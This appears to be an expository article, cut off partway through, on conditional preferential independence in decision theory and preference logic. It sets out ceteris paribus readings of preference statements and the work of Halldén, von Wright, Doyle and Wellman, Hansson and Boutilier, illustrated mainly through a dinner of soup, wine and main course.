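# Conditional preferential independence and the "all else being equal" reading of preference statements

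## Features, outcomes, preference orders and value functions

Conditional preferential independence is a property of preferences over options that differ in several respects. Once the choices in certain respects are fixed, the person ranks the possibilities in another respect the same way, whatever the rest of the option is. For example, a diner may want white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup, regardless of the main course. The idea is linked to a way of reading ordinary statements of preference. If someone says "with fish soup I prefer white wine to red", most listeners would take this to mean "all else being equal" (*ceteris paribus* in the literature), rather than that the speaker prefers every dinner with white wine to every dinner with red.

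Philosophers came to the subject through logic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) gives Sören Halldén's 1957 book *On the Logic of "Better"* as the usual starting point. Decision analysts came to it through helping people with complicated choices. In 1976 Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa explained how independence between features lets an analyst build up a person's preferences from separate pieces. Computer scientists wanted programs such as shopping sites and product configurators to work out what a customer wants from a few remarks. In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004) designed a diagram for this purpose, the conditional preference network, and explained it using a dinner as an example.

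### Describing a dinner by its features

The dinner has three features. The main course is meat or fish, the soup is fish soup or vegetable soup, and the wine is white or red. A *feature*, also called an "attribute" or "variable", is one respect in which the options differ, together with a finite list of values. An *outcome* is a complete option, with one value for every feature. Three features with two values each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 outcomes, including meat with fish soup and white wine, and fish with vegetable soup and red wine.

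A *partial assignment* gives values to some features and leaves the others open. "Fish soup and white wine" is one, and there are two ways to complete it, since the main course may still be meat or fish. The distinction between partial assignments and outcomes matters because people talking about wine or soup are nearly always describing a partial assignment, although the meal they are served is an outcome.

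The choice of features also rests on an assumption about what matters. Two dinners with the same main course, soup and wine count as the same outcome, even if one costs twice as much. This does no harm if the diner is indifferent to price or if all eight dinners cost the same. Otherwise, price has to be added as a fourth feature.

### Ranking the outcomes

A *preference order* is a ranking of all the outcomes that compares every two of them and allows ties. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, explain the notion through a questionnaire in which a person ticks one of three answers for every pair of options: I prefer the first, I prefer the second, or I regard them as equally desirable. The notation o ≽ o′ means that the person finds o at least as good as o′. *Strict preference*, o ≻ o′, means that o ≽ o′ holds and o′ ≽ o does not. *Indifference*, o ∼ o′, means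 that both hold.

The answers to a questionnaire form a preference order if they are complete and transitive. Completeness requires an answer for every pair of outcomes. Transitivity requires that if o ≽ o′ and o′ ≽ o″, then o ≽ o″. Transitivity is a very demanding condition. Eight dinners make 28 pairs, and a diner can answer a three-way question about each pair in 3²⁸ ways, or nearly 23 trillion, of which only 545,835 are transitive.

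People's answers often violate transitivity. Osborne and Rubinstein put a questionnaire of this kind online, with 36 questions about nine holiday packages, each described by a city, a hotel rating, a food rating and a price. By April 2018 about 1,300 people had responded, and only 15% of the responses were free of violations. The median respondent had six inconsistent triples out of a possible 84. Two of the packages were the same weekend in Paris with the features listed in a different order. Almost everyone who compared the two directly called them equal, yet a quarter of the participants gave inconsistent answers because they judged the two descriptions differently against a third package. This is a concern for anyone who describes options by their features. Osborne and Rubinstein call the questionnaire long and exhausting, so some of the inconsistency may be due to fatigue.

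Theorists keep transitivity anyway, mostly as a standard of rationality. Their best-known argument is the money pump, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she prefers. She starts with A and pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She ends up with her original stamp and thirty cents poorer, and the dealer can start again. The argument assumes that she will always pay something for a preferred stamp, however much she has already lost, and a critic can reject that assumption.

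The same entry contains a better objection to transitivity. If a thousand cups of coffee each have one more grain of sugar than the one before, a drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but clearly prefers the first cup to the last. This breaks transitivity even though the drinker has not been careless. The objection hardly applies to the dinner example, though, because people can easily tell meat from fish.

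A complete ranking is useful because it picks out the best option from any menu. The usual objection to completeness is that people can do without it, since someone who must pick one of five objects and knows which is best has no reason to rank the other four. That is right as long as the best one is available. But a diner whose favourite dinner includes white wine still has to choose when the white has run out, and Brafman and Domshlak observe in *Preference Handling* that online shoppers usually do not know what is on offer when they start looking. A harder problem for completeness is that a person may be unable to rank some pairs at all, such as the encyclopedia's example of the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

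*Compact preference representation and combinatorial vote* (Lang 2004) distinguishes indifference, a judgement that two options are equally good, from incomparability, which only means that the person has expressed no preference between them. The distinction matters for statements about soup and wine because Boutilier and colleagues suppose that the diner has a complete order over the eight dinners, which a handful of statements may describe only partially. If the statements leave a pair open, the diner may still have a firm view that nobody has asked about.

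### Putting numbers on the order

A *value function* v assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes and equal numbers for ties. In symbols, v(o) ≥ v(o′) exactly when o ≽ o′. Suppose a diner has settled on meat and ranks the four remaining dinners as follows, best first.

| Dinner, with meat as the main course | v | w |
|---|---|---|
| fish soup, white wine | 4 | 100 |
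| fish soup, red wine | 3 | 9 |
| vegetable soup, red wine | 2 | 8 |
| vegetable soup, white wine | 1 | 0 |

Both columns represent the same order, although the numbers in v fall in even steps and those in w fall by 91, then 1, then 8. The diner gave only a ranking, so the sizes of these gaps are arbitrary. The numbers in w therefore don't show that the diner likes the first dinner far more than the second, or sees little difference between the second and third.

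A function f is increasing if f(x) > f(y) whenever x > y. If v represents an order and f is increasing, then f(v) represents the order too, because f(v(o)) ≥ f(v(o′)) exactly when v(o) ≥ v(o′), which holds exactly when o ≽ o′. In the table, f takes 4 to 100, 3 to 9, 2 to 8 and 1 to 0. Conversely, any two functions that represent the same preferences are related by some strictly increasing function, according to lecture slides from Columbia University. For a finite set, matching the numbers in the two columns rank by rank gives such a function, because both columns follow the same ranking.

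We can therefore learn something about the diner from a claim about the numbers only if the claim remains true under every increasing transformation. After any such transformation, the first dinner still has a higher number than the second. But the numbers for the first and fourth dinners may no longer have the same sum as those for the second and third, since 4 + 1 equals 3 + 2 but 100 + 0 does not equal 9 + 8.

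Economists owe this view of the numbers largely to Vilfredo Pareto, who argued in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should therefore confine themselves to comparisons. Constructing a function whose differences are also meaningful requires more information, such as preferences between lotteries over dinners. Reserving the name *utility function* for functions of this kind avoids confusion, although Osborne and Rubinstein, like many economists, use it for any function that represents a preference order.

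Every preference order on a finite set has a value function. Osborne and Rubinstein prove this by constructing one. They assign 1 to the worst outcome, or to all the outcomes tied for worst, then 2 to the worst of those that remain, and so on until every outcome has a number. Eight dinners without ties receive the numbers 1 to 8.

The recipe can fail on infinite sets. In Gérard Debreu's 1954 example, a person ranks pairs (x, y), where x and y can be any numbers from 0 to 1, by x first and uses y only to break ties. For each x, a value function would have to leave a gap between the number for (x, 0) and the number for (x, 1). These gaps cannot overlap, so each would contain a rational number that no other gap contains. But there are more values of x than there are rational numbers, so no value function exists. This problem never arises with finite lists of values.

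The recipe produces a table with one entry per outcome, which a formula can sometimes replace. Osborne and Rubinstein imagine a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats and a visitor who likes to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. The formula 50r − c + 1, where r is the row and c is the column, reproduces the visitor's ranking of all 2,000 seats.

### Too many outcomes to rank

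Tables grow quickly, because the number of outcomes is the product of the numbers of values the features can take. In Lang's example, a group must agree on a menu, choosing from six first courses, six main courses, six desserts and six wines, which makes 6⁴ = 1,296 possible menus. Twenty features with only two values each make 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 outcomes, and every further two-valued feature doubles the total. Even a consistent person who used transitivity to skip every question settled by earlier answers would typically need about 19 million comparisons to rank those million or so outcomes. At ten seconds each, that would take about six years without a break.

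People lose patience much sooner. In *The paradox of multiple elections*, Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) consider a referendum with three yes-or-no propositions, which has eight possible results. In a passage that Lang quotes, they expect the voter's task to become burdensome beyond "eight or so combinations". The dinner example, with its eight outcomes, is at that limit.

Deciding each feature separately avoids the long list, but it can produce a combination that nobody voted for. If three voters fill in their ballots as no-no-yes, no-yes-no and yes-yes-yes, the majority on each proposition gives no-yes-yes. Brams and colleagues show that the winning combination can even be the one with the fewest votes of all eight. Lang points out that separate decisions would be harmless if voters' preferences for each course did not depend on the other courses, since the menu would then split into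 four easy choices among six items. But one of his voters prefers mushroom risotto as a first course unless the main course is a vegetable curry, in which case the voter prefers smoked salmon.

That voter gets around the problem in the usual way, by making general statements about features. Brafman and Domshlak give the example of a car buyer who prefers automatic to manual transmission in a minivan. The statement is easy to make and bears on a very large number of pairs of cars. But it compares partial assignments, while a preference order ranks outcomes, and there is more than one way to turn such a comparison into a ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences notes that a person who prefers having a dog to having a cat may mean that a dog and no cat is better than a cat and no dog. A cat owner who says the same thing may mean that having both animals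 would be better than having only the cat.

An interpretation of a general preference statement must specify which pairs of outcomes the statement ranks and which it leaves open. A further question is when a set of such statements yields a numerical value function. Any complete order over finitely many outcomes has a value function, but a handful of statements may not determine a complete order, or may contradict one another. Even a complete order may have no value function simpler than a full table listing a value for each outcome. If the value function is a sum with a separate term for each feature, twenty two-valued features require 40 numbers instead of the 1,048,576 in the full table.

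## What "all else being equal" means in a preference statement

While the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson and his wife were discussing which table to buy, he said that a round table is better than a square one. As Hansson explains in *Pairwise Combinative Preferences* (2001), he meant that a round table is better than a square table that does not differ from it significantly in height, wood, finish, price and so on, not that any round table is better than any square one. Listeners understand this easily, but it is harder to state a rule that gives such remarks their intended meaning, and logicians have proposed several since the 1950s.

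### The simplest rule leaves only three levels

Let p and q be conditions that an outcome may or may not meet, such as "the table is round". Under the simplest rule, "p is better than q" means that every outcome that meets p is at least as good as every outcome that meets q. Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, rejected this rule because of its consequences when someone makes more than one such statement.

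Suppose a job seeker says that high-paying jobs are better than low-paying ones, and that jobs with short hours are better than jobs with long hours. If "better" means that every job of one kind is at least as good as every job of the other, a high-paying job with long hours must tie with a low-paying job with short hours, since her statement about pay makes the first at least as good as the second and her statement about hours makes the second at least as good as the first. She then cannot say that she would accept long hours in return for high pay. If "better" means that every job of one kind is strictly better than every job of the other, her two statements contradict each other.

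The same thing happens with any number of statements of the form "p is better than not p". Doyle and Wellman assume only that, for any two of the conditions, some outcome meets one and fails the other, and vice versa. They show that outcomes that meet every condition are at the top, outcomes that meet none are at the bottom, and all the others tie in between.

To prove this, suppose x and y each meet some but not all of the conditions. If x meets a condition that y fails, the statement about that condition makes x at least as good as y. Otherwise, y meets every condition that x meets. Take a condition *a* that both meet and a condition *b* that y fails. Some outcome z fails *a* and meets *b*. Then x is at least as good as z because of *a*, and z is at least as good as y because of *b*, so x is at least as good as y by transitivity. Swapping x and y in the argument shows that y is also at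 least as good as x, so they tie. With ten two-valued features and a preferred value for each, 1,022 of the 1,024 outcomes would tie.

The job seeker said nothing to suggest that she was indifferent, and neither did the music lover in Hansson's *Constructing Combinative Preferences* (2001), who prefers orchestral to chamber music and Baroque to Romantic. Hansson asks how this person rates Baroque chamber music against Romantic orchestral music. The sensible answer is that we don't know yet, but the simplest rule would make the two kinds of music equally good.

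One way to weaken the rule is to compare only the best outcomes of each kind, or only the worst. Another, suggested by the remark about the table, is to compare only outcomes that are alike in other respects.

### Halldén's and von Wright's rules

A logician has to deal with compatible conditions before deciding what "alike" means. Someone who prefers a dog to a cat, for example, might have both. Sören Halldén's 1957 system leaves such outcomes out of the comparison by reading "p is better than q" as "p and not q is better than q and not p", which logicians call conjunctive expansion. Doyle and Wellman's reason for it is that when two outcomes both meet p, the only relevant difference between them is whether they meet q, so comparing them does not compare p with q.

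Georg Henrik von Wright made conjunctive expansion part of his own logic of preference in 1963. *Everything Else Being Equal* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2009) summarises his system in five principles, including expansion. Two others are familiar from preferences between outcomes. Strict preference is asymmetric, meaning that nobody strictly prefers both p to q and q to p, and it is transitive. Another principle covers "or", so a traveller who would rather fly than go by bus or train must prefer the plane to the bus and also to the train.

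Von Wright's remaining principle, *amplification*, is his version of "all else being equal". For any condition r that neither p nor q mentions, p is better than q exactly when "p and r" is better than "q and r" and "p and not r" is better than "q and not r". For example, a walker who prefers her raincoat to her umbrella must prefer the raincoat whether she has her boots in both cases or in neither. She may still prefer the umbrella with boots to the raincoat without boots, because amplification does not cover pairs in which only one option includes boots.

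Whether amplification applies to r depends on the wording of p and q, which conflicts with the assumption, noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, that logicians can usually replace an expression with a logically equivalent one. "The raincoat" is equivalent to "the raincoat with boots, or the raincoat without boots", and "the umbrella" can be expanded in the same way. If we make both replacements and then apply the principle for "or", one result is that the raincoat without boots is better than the umbrella with boots, a comparison that amplification was supposed to leave open.

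A contradiction follows if the walker also prefers boots to no boots and always takes exactly one of the raincoat and the umbrella. The same steps, starting from her preference for boots, then show that the umbrella with boots is better than the raincoat without boots. This contradicts the previous result, so two ordinary preferences have become inconsistent. A logician who wants to keep amplification and the principle for "or" has to restrict substitution. Doyle and Wellman blame the problem on von Wright's syntactic treatment of "all else", which he defined by the words in the sentence.

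Conjunctive expansion has a problem when one condition implies the other. Hansson's example is "working hard and earning a lot is better than working hard". After expansion, the first side becomes "working hard and earning a lot, and not working hard", which no life can satisfy. Because there are no pairs to compare, the statement and its reverse are both trivially true of everyone, including people who hate money. Doyle and Wellman accept this consequence, and on their definition any condition is exactly as good as anything it implies.

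As Bienvenu, Lang and Wilson (2010) explain in *From Preference Logics to Preference Languages, and Back*, Hansson avoided this problem by replacing "p and not q" with an expression p/q, which means "p and not q" if that is consistent and p if it is not. In the example, one side becomes "working hard and earning a lot" and the other becomes "working hard and not earning a lot". The statement now compares hard-working lives with and without the money, which is surely what the speaker had in mind.

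### Which things are equal

Bienvenu and colleagues introduced a notation that makes the various proposals easier to compare. They write α ▷ β ‖ F, read as "α over β with F fixed", where α and β are conditions and F is a set of conditions. Two outcomes *agree on F* if, for each condition in F, either both meet it or both fail it. The statement is true of a preference order if o ≻ o′ whenever o meets α, o′ meets β, and the two outcomes agree on F. A weak version, written with ⊵, replaces "better than" with "at least as good as".

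A larger F makes a preference statement weaker, because the statement ranks fewer pairs. In the dinner example, "white wine over red with the soup and the main course fixed" ranks 4 of the 28 pairs of dinners. With only the soup fixed it ranks 8, because the main courses may now differ, and with nothing fixed it ranks 16. Some formal languages let speakers make stronger statements by allowing chosen features to vary. A precondition appears on both sides of the comparison, so "fish soup and white wine over fish soup and red wine, with the main course fixed" ranks only 2 pairs.

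In the simplest rule, F is empty. Von Wright's rule corresponds to "p and not q over q and not p", where F contains every feature that p and q do not mention.

Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991), in *A Logic of Relative Desire*, had already proposed a rule that does not depend on wording, in which F contains every feature that makes no difference to whether p or q holds. "The raincoat with boots, or the raincoat without boots" mentions boots, but its truth does not depend on them, so the boots stay fixed. Logically equivalent sentences depend on the same features, so replacing one with another does not change F.

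Their rule also avoids the three levels. The job seeker's two statements now imply that a high-paying job with short hours is at least as good as any other, and that a low-paying job with long hours is no better than any other. The other two jobs may come in either order. In general, if someone has a preferred value for each of several independent two-valued features, an outcome is at least as good as any outcome that differs from it only by having the less preferred value for some features. Doyle and colleagues prove that in every other pair, either outcome may be preferred. With ten features, the rule ranks 58,025 of the 523,776 pairs, or about 11%.

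Even so, F still changes when p or q does. Suppose the walker prefers her raincoat to her umbrella. "The raincoat without boots is better than the umbrella" looks like a special case of that preference, since it concerns only some of the outcomes with a raincoat. But the new statement depends on boots, so boots are no longer in F, and the raincoat without boots must now be better than the umbrella with boots. Van Benthem and colleagues use this kind of failure to argue for stating explicitly what is held equal. In their logic, each preference has its own list Γ of fixed formulas, which plays the role of F. If Γ contains boots in both statements, the second follows from the first.

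Making Γ explicit also let them check von Wright's principles one at a time. Amplification and the principle for "or" are theorems. Asymmetry holds as long as there are outcomes to compare. Transitivity holds if Γ stays the same throughout and there are outcomes that meet the middle condition and so link the other two. Conjunctive expansion holds in only one direction, because their basic comparison does not exclude outcomes that meet both p and q. If such an outcome exists, "p is better than q" would require it to be better than itself.

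None of these rules deals with the word "significantly" in Hansson's explanation of his remark. A shopper can fairly compare the shapes of two tables even if one costs £400 and the other £405. Doyle and Wellman's 1994 theory can allow for such small differences. They define a *contextual equivalence* as a function that takes a set of conditions and sorts the outcomes into groups, where outcomes in the same group count as having all else equal. Then p is at least as good as q if, within each group, every outcome that meets p and not q is at least as good as every outcome that meets q and not p. The groups may be price bands of £50, for instance.

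On a finite set of outcomes, this too amounts to choosing F, since F can contain one condition for each group. But as Bienvenu and colleagues point out, Doyle and Wellman do not say how to find the right groups, so their definition, though general, is more like a framework for defining rules than a specific rule.

Price bands can separate tables at £399 and £401 while grouping tables at £401 and £449. Hansson's alternative is to compare pairs that are as similar as possible, but this cannot always be expressed as a choice of F. Suppose that a shop has round tables 70 cm and 74 cm high and square ones 72 cm and 76 cm high, all otherwise alike. The most similar round and square tables differ by 2 cm, which gives three pairs, 70 with 72, 74 with 72, and 74 with 76. Unlike similarity, agreement on F carries over from pair to pair. If the two tables in each pair agree on F, then all four tables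 do, and the 70 cm table could also be compared with the 76 cm one.

The scope of "all" in "all else being equal" also has to be limited. Many logicians treat outcomes as possible worlds, which settle every question. Hansson (1996), in *What is ceteris paribus preference?*, argues for alternatives that are complete only for the context. If a sentence appears in the description of one alternative, the others must also settle whether it is true or false, but nothing else has to appear. The descriptions of the tables would cover wood and price but not the weather on the day of purchase. Outcomes built from a finite list of features, like the eight dinners, are complete in this limited sense.

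### Problems with features

Whichever rule we choose, whether a preference statement is true can depend on how we describe the outcomes. Doyle and colleagues give the example of a person who would rather not stand in the rain, and who prefers to wear a raincoat in the rain but not when it is dry. Read ceteris paribus, these preferences rank the four possible outcomes from best to worst as dry without a coat, dry with a coat, in the rain with a coat, and in the rain without one. "Wearing a coat is better than not wearing one, all else being equal" is false, and so is its opposite. But if only the rainy outcomes are possible, wearing a coat is better. Learning which outcomes are possible can therefore make a preference appear or disappear.

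We can also describe the same four outcomes as *suitable*, if the person wears a coat in the rain or goes without one in the dry, and *unsuitable* otherwise. Whether a suitable outcome is better than an unsuitable one, all else being equal, depends on what "all else" is. If it is the weather, the suitable outcome is better, since a coat is better in the rain and no coat is better in the dry. If it is the coat, the suitable outcome is not always better, because for someone wearing a coat it is the rainy one, which is worse. The order over outcomes is the same in both cases. Any two of the three features (coat, weather and suitability) are enough to identify an outcome, so logic alone does not tell us which two to use. People usually agree on this without discussion, but for a formal rule somebody has to choose.

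Linked features create a further difficulty. Doyle and Wellman imagine a population with only five kinds of people: tall and thin, tall and trim, medium and thin, medium and trim, and short and fat. People in it are therefore short if and only if they are fat. Suppose someone says that taller is better and thinner is better, all else being equal. These statements rank the first four kinds, except for "tall and trim" against "medium and thin". But they give no information about how short, fat people compare with anyone else, because nobody differs from them in height alone or in weight alone. This is odd, because short, fat people have the worst value on both features.

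Doyle and Wellman suggest adding fictitious people, here ones who are short and trim. Tall and trim would then be at least as good as short and trim, which would be at least as good as short and fat. This gives the expected answer, but it relies on preferences about people who do not exist. Hansson's rule would not need them, because it could compare short, fat people with the most similar people of medium height.

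The same gaps can make preferences between conditions intransitive, even when preferences between outcomes are transitive. In one trivial case, there are only two dinners, fish and meat, and the diner prefers meat. On Doyle and Wellman's definition, fish is at least as good as "fish or meat", because no dinner is fish without being fish or meat. For a similar reason, "fish or meat" is at least as good as meat. Transitivity would imply that fish is at least as good as meat, which is false.

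Hansson's p/q removes this particular example, since it compares fish with meat in both steps and the first step then fails. Missing outcomes cause more serious trouble. Suppose a walker can take any combination of boots, an umbrella and a raincoat. She thinks that boots are better than an umbrella and that an umbrella is better than a raincoat, with the remaining item the same in both cases. It follows that boots are better than a raincoat:

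- If she has the umbrella either way, boots and umbrella are better than boots and raincoat, which are better than umbrella and raincoat.
- If she does not have the umbrella, boots alone are better than the umbrella alone, which is better than the raincoat alone.

Doyle and colleagues prove that this kind of reasoning is valid for simple conditions that are independent of one another. But the first chain goes through boots and raincoat with no umbrella. If the walker cannot have that combination, she can prefer umbrella and raincoat to umbrella and boots without contradicting anything she said. The fixed item also changes. It is the raincoat in one statement, the boots in the other, and the umbrella in the conclusion. This is why van Benthem and colleagues tie transitivity to a constant Γ.

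### All else equal and all else normal

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preference logic describes a man who prefers red wine to white, all else being equal, but not if only the red is poisonous. Does the exception make his statement false?

If "all else" has to be equal, the answer again depends on the features. If one feature is whether the wine in his glass is poisonous, a glass of poisoned red and a glass of safe white differ in two respects, so his statement does not rank them and may well be true. If the features are instead whether the red bottle is poisoned and whether the white bottle is poisoned, they stay the same whichever bottle he pours from. When only the red bottle is poisoned, he then prefers white wine with everything else equal, so his statement is false, even though nobody would accuse him of lying about his taste in wine.

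The other reading of ceteris paribus is "all else being normal". On this reading, the man prefers red wine in normal circumstances, so his statement does not apply to poisoned bottles. Van Benthem and colleagues illustrate the difference with a person who prefers red wine to white unless there is fish. If normal meals have no fish, the preference for red holds on the normality reading. With the food held equal, an unconditional preference for red is false, because the person prefers white with fish.

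Suppose N is the condition that circumstances are normal. In the notation of Bienvenu and colleagues, the normality reading adds N to both sides, giving "N and red over N and white". The equality reading puts N into F, giving "red over white with N fixed". This is equivalent to a pair of statements, one for normal circumstances and one for abnormal ones, so equality with respect to N is the stronger claim. A speaker can combine the readings, for example by saying that in normal circumstances red is better than white with the food fixed.

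The normality reading is easy to formalise only when somebody can list the normal circumstances. A wine drinker trying to list them would have to exclude poison, corked bottles, allergies, religious fasts and much else that has not occurred to him. For such cases, van Benthem and colleagues point to non-monotonic logic, in which a reasoner may have to withdraw a conclusion after learning something new. The usual method ranks circumstances by how normal they are and applies the statement only to the most normal. In 1993 Craig Boutilier proposed a logic of preference along these lines. Doyle and Wellman thought that Boutilier's approach better captured how preferences serve as defaults, whereas their own could express preferences that hold in every context.

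The equality reading has the advantage that new information never overturns a weak preference. If p is at least as good as q, all else being equal, this remains true when some outcomes turn out to be impossible, because the remaining comparisons were already covered. The normality reading doesn't guarantee this, since the remaining outcomes may all be abnormal. It also requires knowing what the speaker regards as normal, which is partly a matter of belief, while the equality reading requires only a list of features and a ranking of outcomes. The drawback of the equality reading is that the speaker has to state the exceptions, as the diner does by saying "with fish soup" before "I prefer white wine to red".

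## Conditional preferential independence

The statement "with fish soup I prefer white wine to red, all else being equal" is true only of someone whose taste in wine, given fish soup, does not depend on the main course. Decision analysts call this property *preferential independence*. It is a property of a preference order, so a person's preferences can have it even if they have never stated any of them.

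### The definitions

Divide the features into two sets, X and Y. An outcome then combines an assignment x to the features in X with an assignment y to the features in Y, and we write it as xy. X is *preferentially independent* of Y if, for all assignments x₁ and x₂ to X and all assignments y₁ and y₂ to Y,

x₁y₁ ≽ x₂y₁ if and only if x₁y₂ ≽ x₂y₂.

The left side compares x₁ with x₂ when Y is y₁ in both outcomes, and the right side compares them when Y is y₂ in both. The condition therefore requires the person to rank the assignments to X in the same order whatever fixed values the features in Y take.

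The table gives each dinner's place in the ranking of the diner who has settled on meat.

| | white wine | red wine |
|---|---|---|
| fish soup | 1st | 2nd |
| vegetable soup | 4th | 3rd |

Within each column, fish soup is better than vegetable soup, both with white wine (1st against 4th) and with red wine (2nd against 3rd), so soup is preferentially independent of wine. Within each row, the better wine depends on the soup. White is better with fish soup and red is better with vegetable soup, so wine is not preferentially independent of soup.

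Independence can fail without a preference reversing. Suppose someone prefers white wine with fish soup and doesn't mind which wine comes with vegetable soup. Red is at least as good as white with vegetable soup but not with fish soup, so the definition is not met. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) defines failure more narrowly, calling a priority *inseparable* only if a strict preference between two values reverses when other features change. It argues that realistic priorities can reverse in this way.

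For the conditional form, divide the features into three sets, X, Y and Z, and let z be one assignment to Z. X is *conditionally preferentially independent* of Y given z if, for all x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂,

x₁y₁z ≽ x₂y₁z if and only if x₁y₂z ≽ x₂y₂z.

This definition restricts the first one to outcomes in which Z has the value z. If the condition holds for every assignment z, then X is conditionally preferentially independent of Y given the set Z. The ranking of X may change when Z changes, but not when only Y changes.

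The main course is a third feature in the dinner example. The diner does not want two fish courses, and when the main course is fish, the diner's preference order is vegetable soup with red ≻ vegetable soup with white ≻ fish soup with white ≻ fish soup with red. The diner still prefers white with fish soup and red with vegetable soup, so wine is conditionally independent of the main course given the soup. Soup depends on the main course, since the diner prefers fish soup before meat and vegetable soup before fish. But for either main course, the diner ranks the soups the same way with both wines, so soup is conditionally independent of wine given the main course.

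Independence given one assignment to a set of features is weaker than independence given the set, which must hold for every assignment. Another diner might always want white wine with fish soup. With vegetable soup, the same diner might want red if the main course is meat and white if it is fish. This diner's preference over wine is independent of the main course given fish soup but not given vegetable soup, so it is not independent given the feature "soup".

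### How common independence is

Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony (2011), in *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance*, describe a computer buyer who always prefers a larger screen, so screen size is preferentially independent of everything else. The buyer's preferred operating system depends only on the processor (Linux with an AMD chip, Windows XP with an Intel one), so it is conditionally independent of the other features given the processor. Brafman and colleagues call the unconditional property strong and "therefore not very common".

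Independence is rare among all possible preference orders. In a random strict ranking of the outcomes of n two-valued features, a given feature is independent of the others only if the same value ranks higher in all 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs of outcomes that differ in that feature alone. The probability of this is 1/2 for two features, 1/8 for three, 1/128 for four and 1/32,768 for five. *The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters* (Beveridge and Calaway, 2018) cites a more general result by Hodge and TerHaar. As the number of features grows, the probability that a random order has no independent set of features, other than the empty set and the full set, tends to 1.

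But people do not pick their preferences at random, and someone's reasons for wanting a large screen may have nothing to do with the operating system. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013; first published in 1995) considers a stronger kind of independence that also covers preferences between lotteries. Bacchus and Grove think that judgements of this independence are "fairly natural and common", because they are about relevance, which people judge quite well. Neither paper offers data on how often people's preferences are independent.

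As in the raincoat example, the answer also depends on the choice of features. If we describe the four dinners by the soup and by whether the wine suits it, each feature is independent of the other, although the ranking of the dinners stays the same. A suitable wine is better with either soup, and fish soup is better whether or not the wine is suitable.

### Independence has a direction

In the table, soup is independent of wine but wine is not independent of soup, so it would be misleading to call the two features simply independent or not independent. Beveridge and Calaway give the same pattern in the example of a shopper who prefers burgers and buns to burgers alone, burgers alone to neither, and neither to buns alone. This shopper wants burgers whether or not the shop has buns, but wants buns only if it has burgers. They point out that a voter could rank the results of a referendum on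 a new sports team and a new stadium in the same way. That voter can decide how to vote on the team without guessing the stadium result, but must guess the team result to decide on the stadium.

One-way independence is not unusual when there are only two features with two values each. Of the 24 strict rankings of the four dinners, each feature is independent of the other in 8, and neither is independent in another 8. Only soup is independent in 4, and only wine is independent in the remaining 4.

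The definition is one-directional, but its wording can hide this. In *Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements* (2013, first published in 1999), Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues wrote that "X and Y are conditionally preferentially independent", which sounds mutual, but their formula concerns only the ranking of X. In their 2004 paper, they wrote that X is independent *of* Y.

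Conditional independence in probability is symmetric. If learning which soup a guest ordered doesn't help a waiter predict the wine, then learning the wine doesn't help the waiter predict the soup.

Putting numbers on the four dinners helps to explain why preferences are different. Give them the values 4, 3, 2 and 1, from best to worst. Changing the wine from red to white adds 1 with fish soup and subtracts 1 with vegetable soup, so the two effects differ by 2. Changing the soup from vegetable to fish adds 3 with white wine and 1 with red, and these effects also differ by 2. With the values 100, 9, 8 and 0, the difference is 99 in both cases. The two differences are always equal, because both are

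v(fish, white) − v(fish, red) − v(vegetable, white) + v(vegetable, red).

The interaction between soup and wine is therefore the same size in both directions. But preferential independence depends only on whether each change improves the meal, worsens it or does neither. Fish soup improves the meal with both wines (+3 and +1), while white wine improves it with one soup and worsens it with the other (+1 and −1).

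A definition that uses the sizes of the differences is symmetric. Brafman and Engel (2010), in *Decomposed Utility Functions and Graphical Models for Reasoning about Preferences*, built such a definition on conditional utility. As Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, explains, the conditional utility u(a | b) is u(a, b) − u(b), the amount that a adds when b is already given. A is independent of B given C if u(a | b, c) = u(a | c) for all values, or in full

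u(a, b, c) − u(b, c) = u(a, c) − u(c).

Rearranging the terms gives u(a, b, c) − u(a, c) = u(b, c) − u(c), which means B is independent of A given C. Vassend proves that this relation obeys the standard rules of probabilistic independence if it meets one mild consistency condition. Using the relation requires numbers whose differences are meaningful, which a ranking alone does not provide.

### Which rules carry over from probability

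Statisticians have rules for deriving one independence from another. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) lists several, including symmetry, decomposition and weak union. Without symmetry, a rule about the features on one side of the relation no longer implies the corresponding rule for the other side. *Asymmetric separation for local independence graphs* (2012) addresses this by redefining the rules for another relation that lacks symmetry.

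The table compares some of these rules for three sets of features A, B and C that together make up all the features.

| If | then | In probability | For preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is independent of B given C | B is independent of A given C | valid | not valid |
| A is independent of {B, C} | A is independent of C given B | valid | valid |
| {A, B} is independent of C | A is independent of C given B | valid | valid |
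| A is independent of C given B, and of B given C | A is independent of {B, C} | valid if every combination of values has a positive probability | valid |
| A is independent of C given B, and B is independent of C given A | {A, B} is independent of C | valid if every combination of values has a positive probability | not valid |

If {A, B} is independent of C, then A is independent of C given B. This is because comparing a₁ with a₂ while B has the value b is the same as comparing a₁b with a₂b. These are two assignments to {A, B}, and by assumption their ranking does not depend on C.

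If A is independent of C given B, and of B given C, then A is independent of B and C together. Suppose a₁ is better than a₂ when the other features are b₁ and c₁. If c₁ changes to c₂, a₁ is still better because A is independent of C given B. If b₁ then changes to b₂, a₁ is still better because A is independent of B given C.

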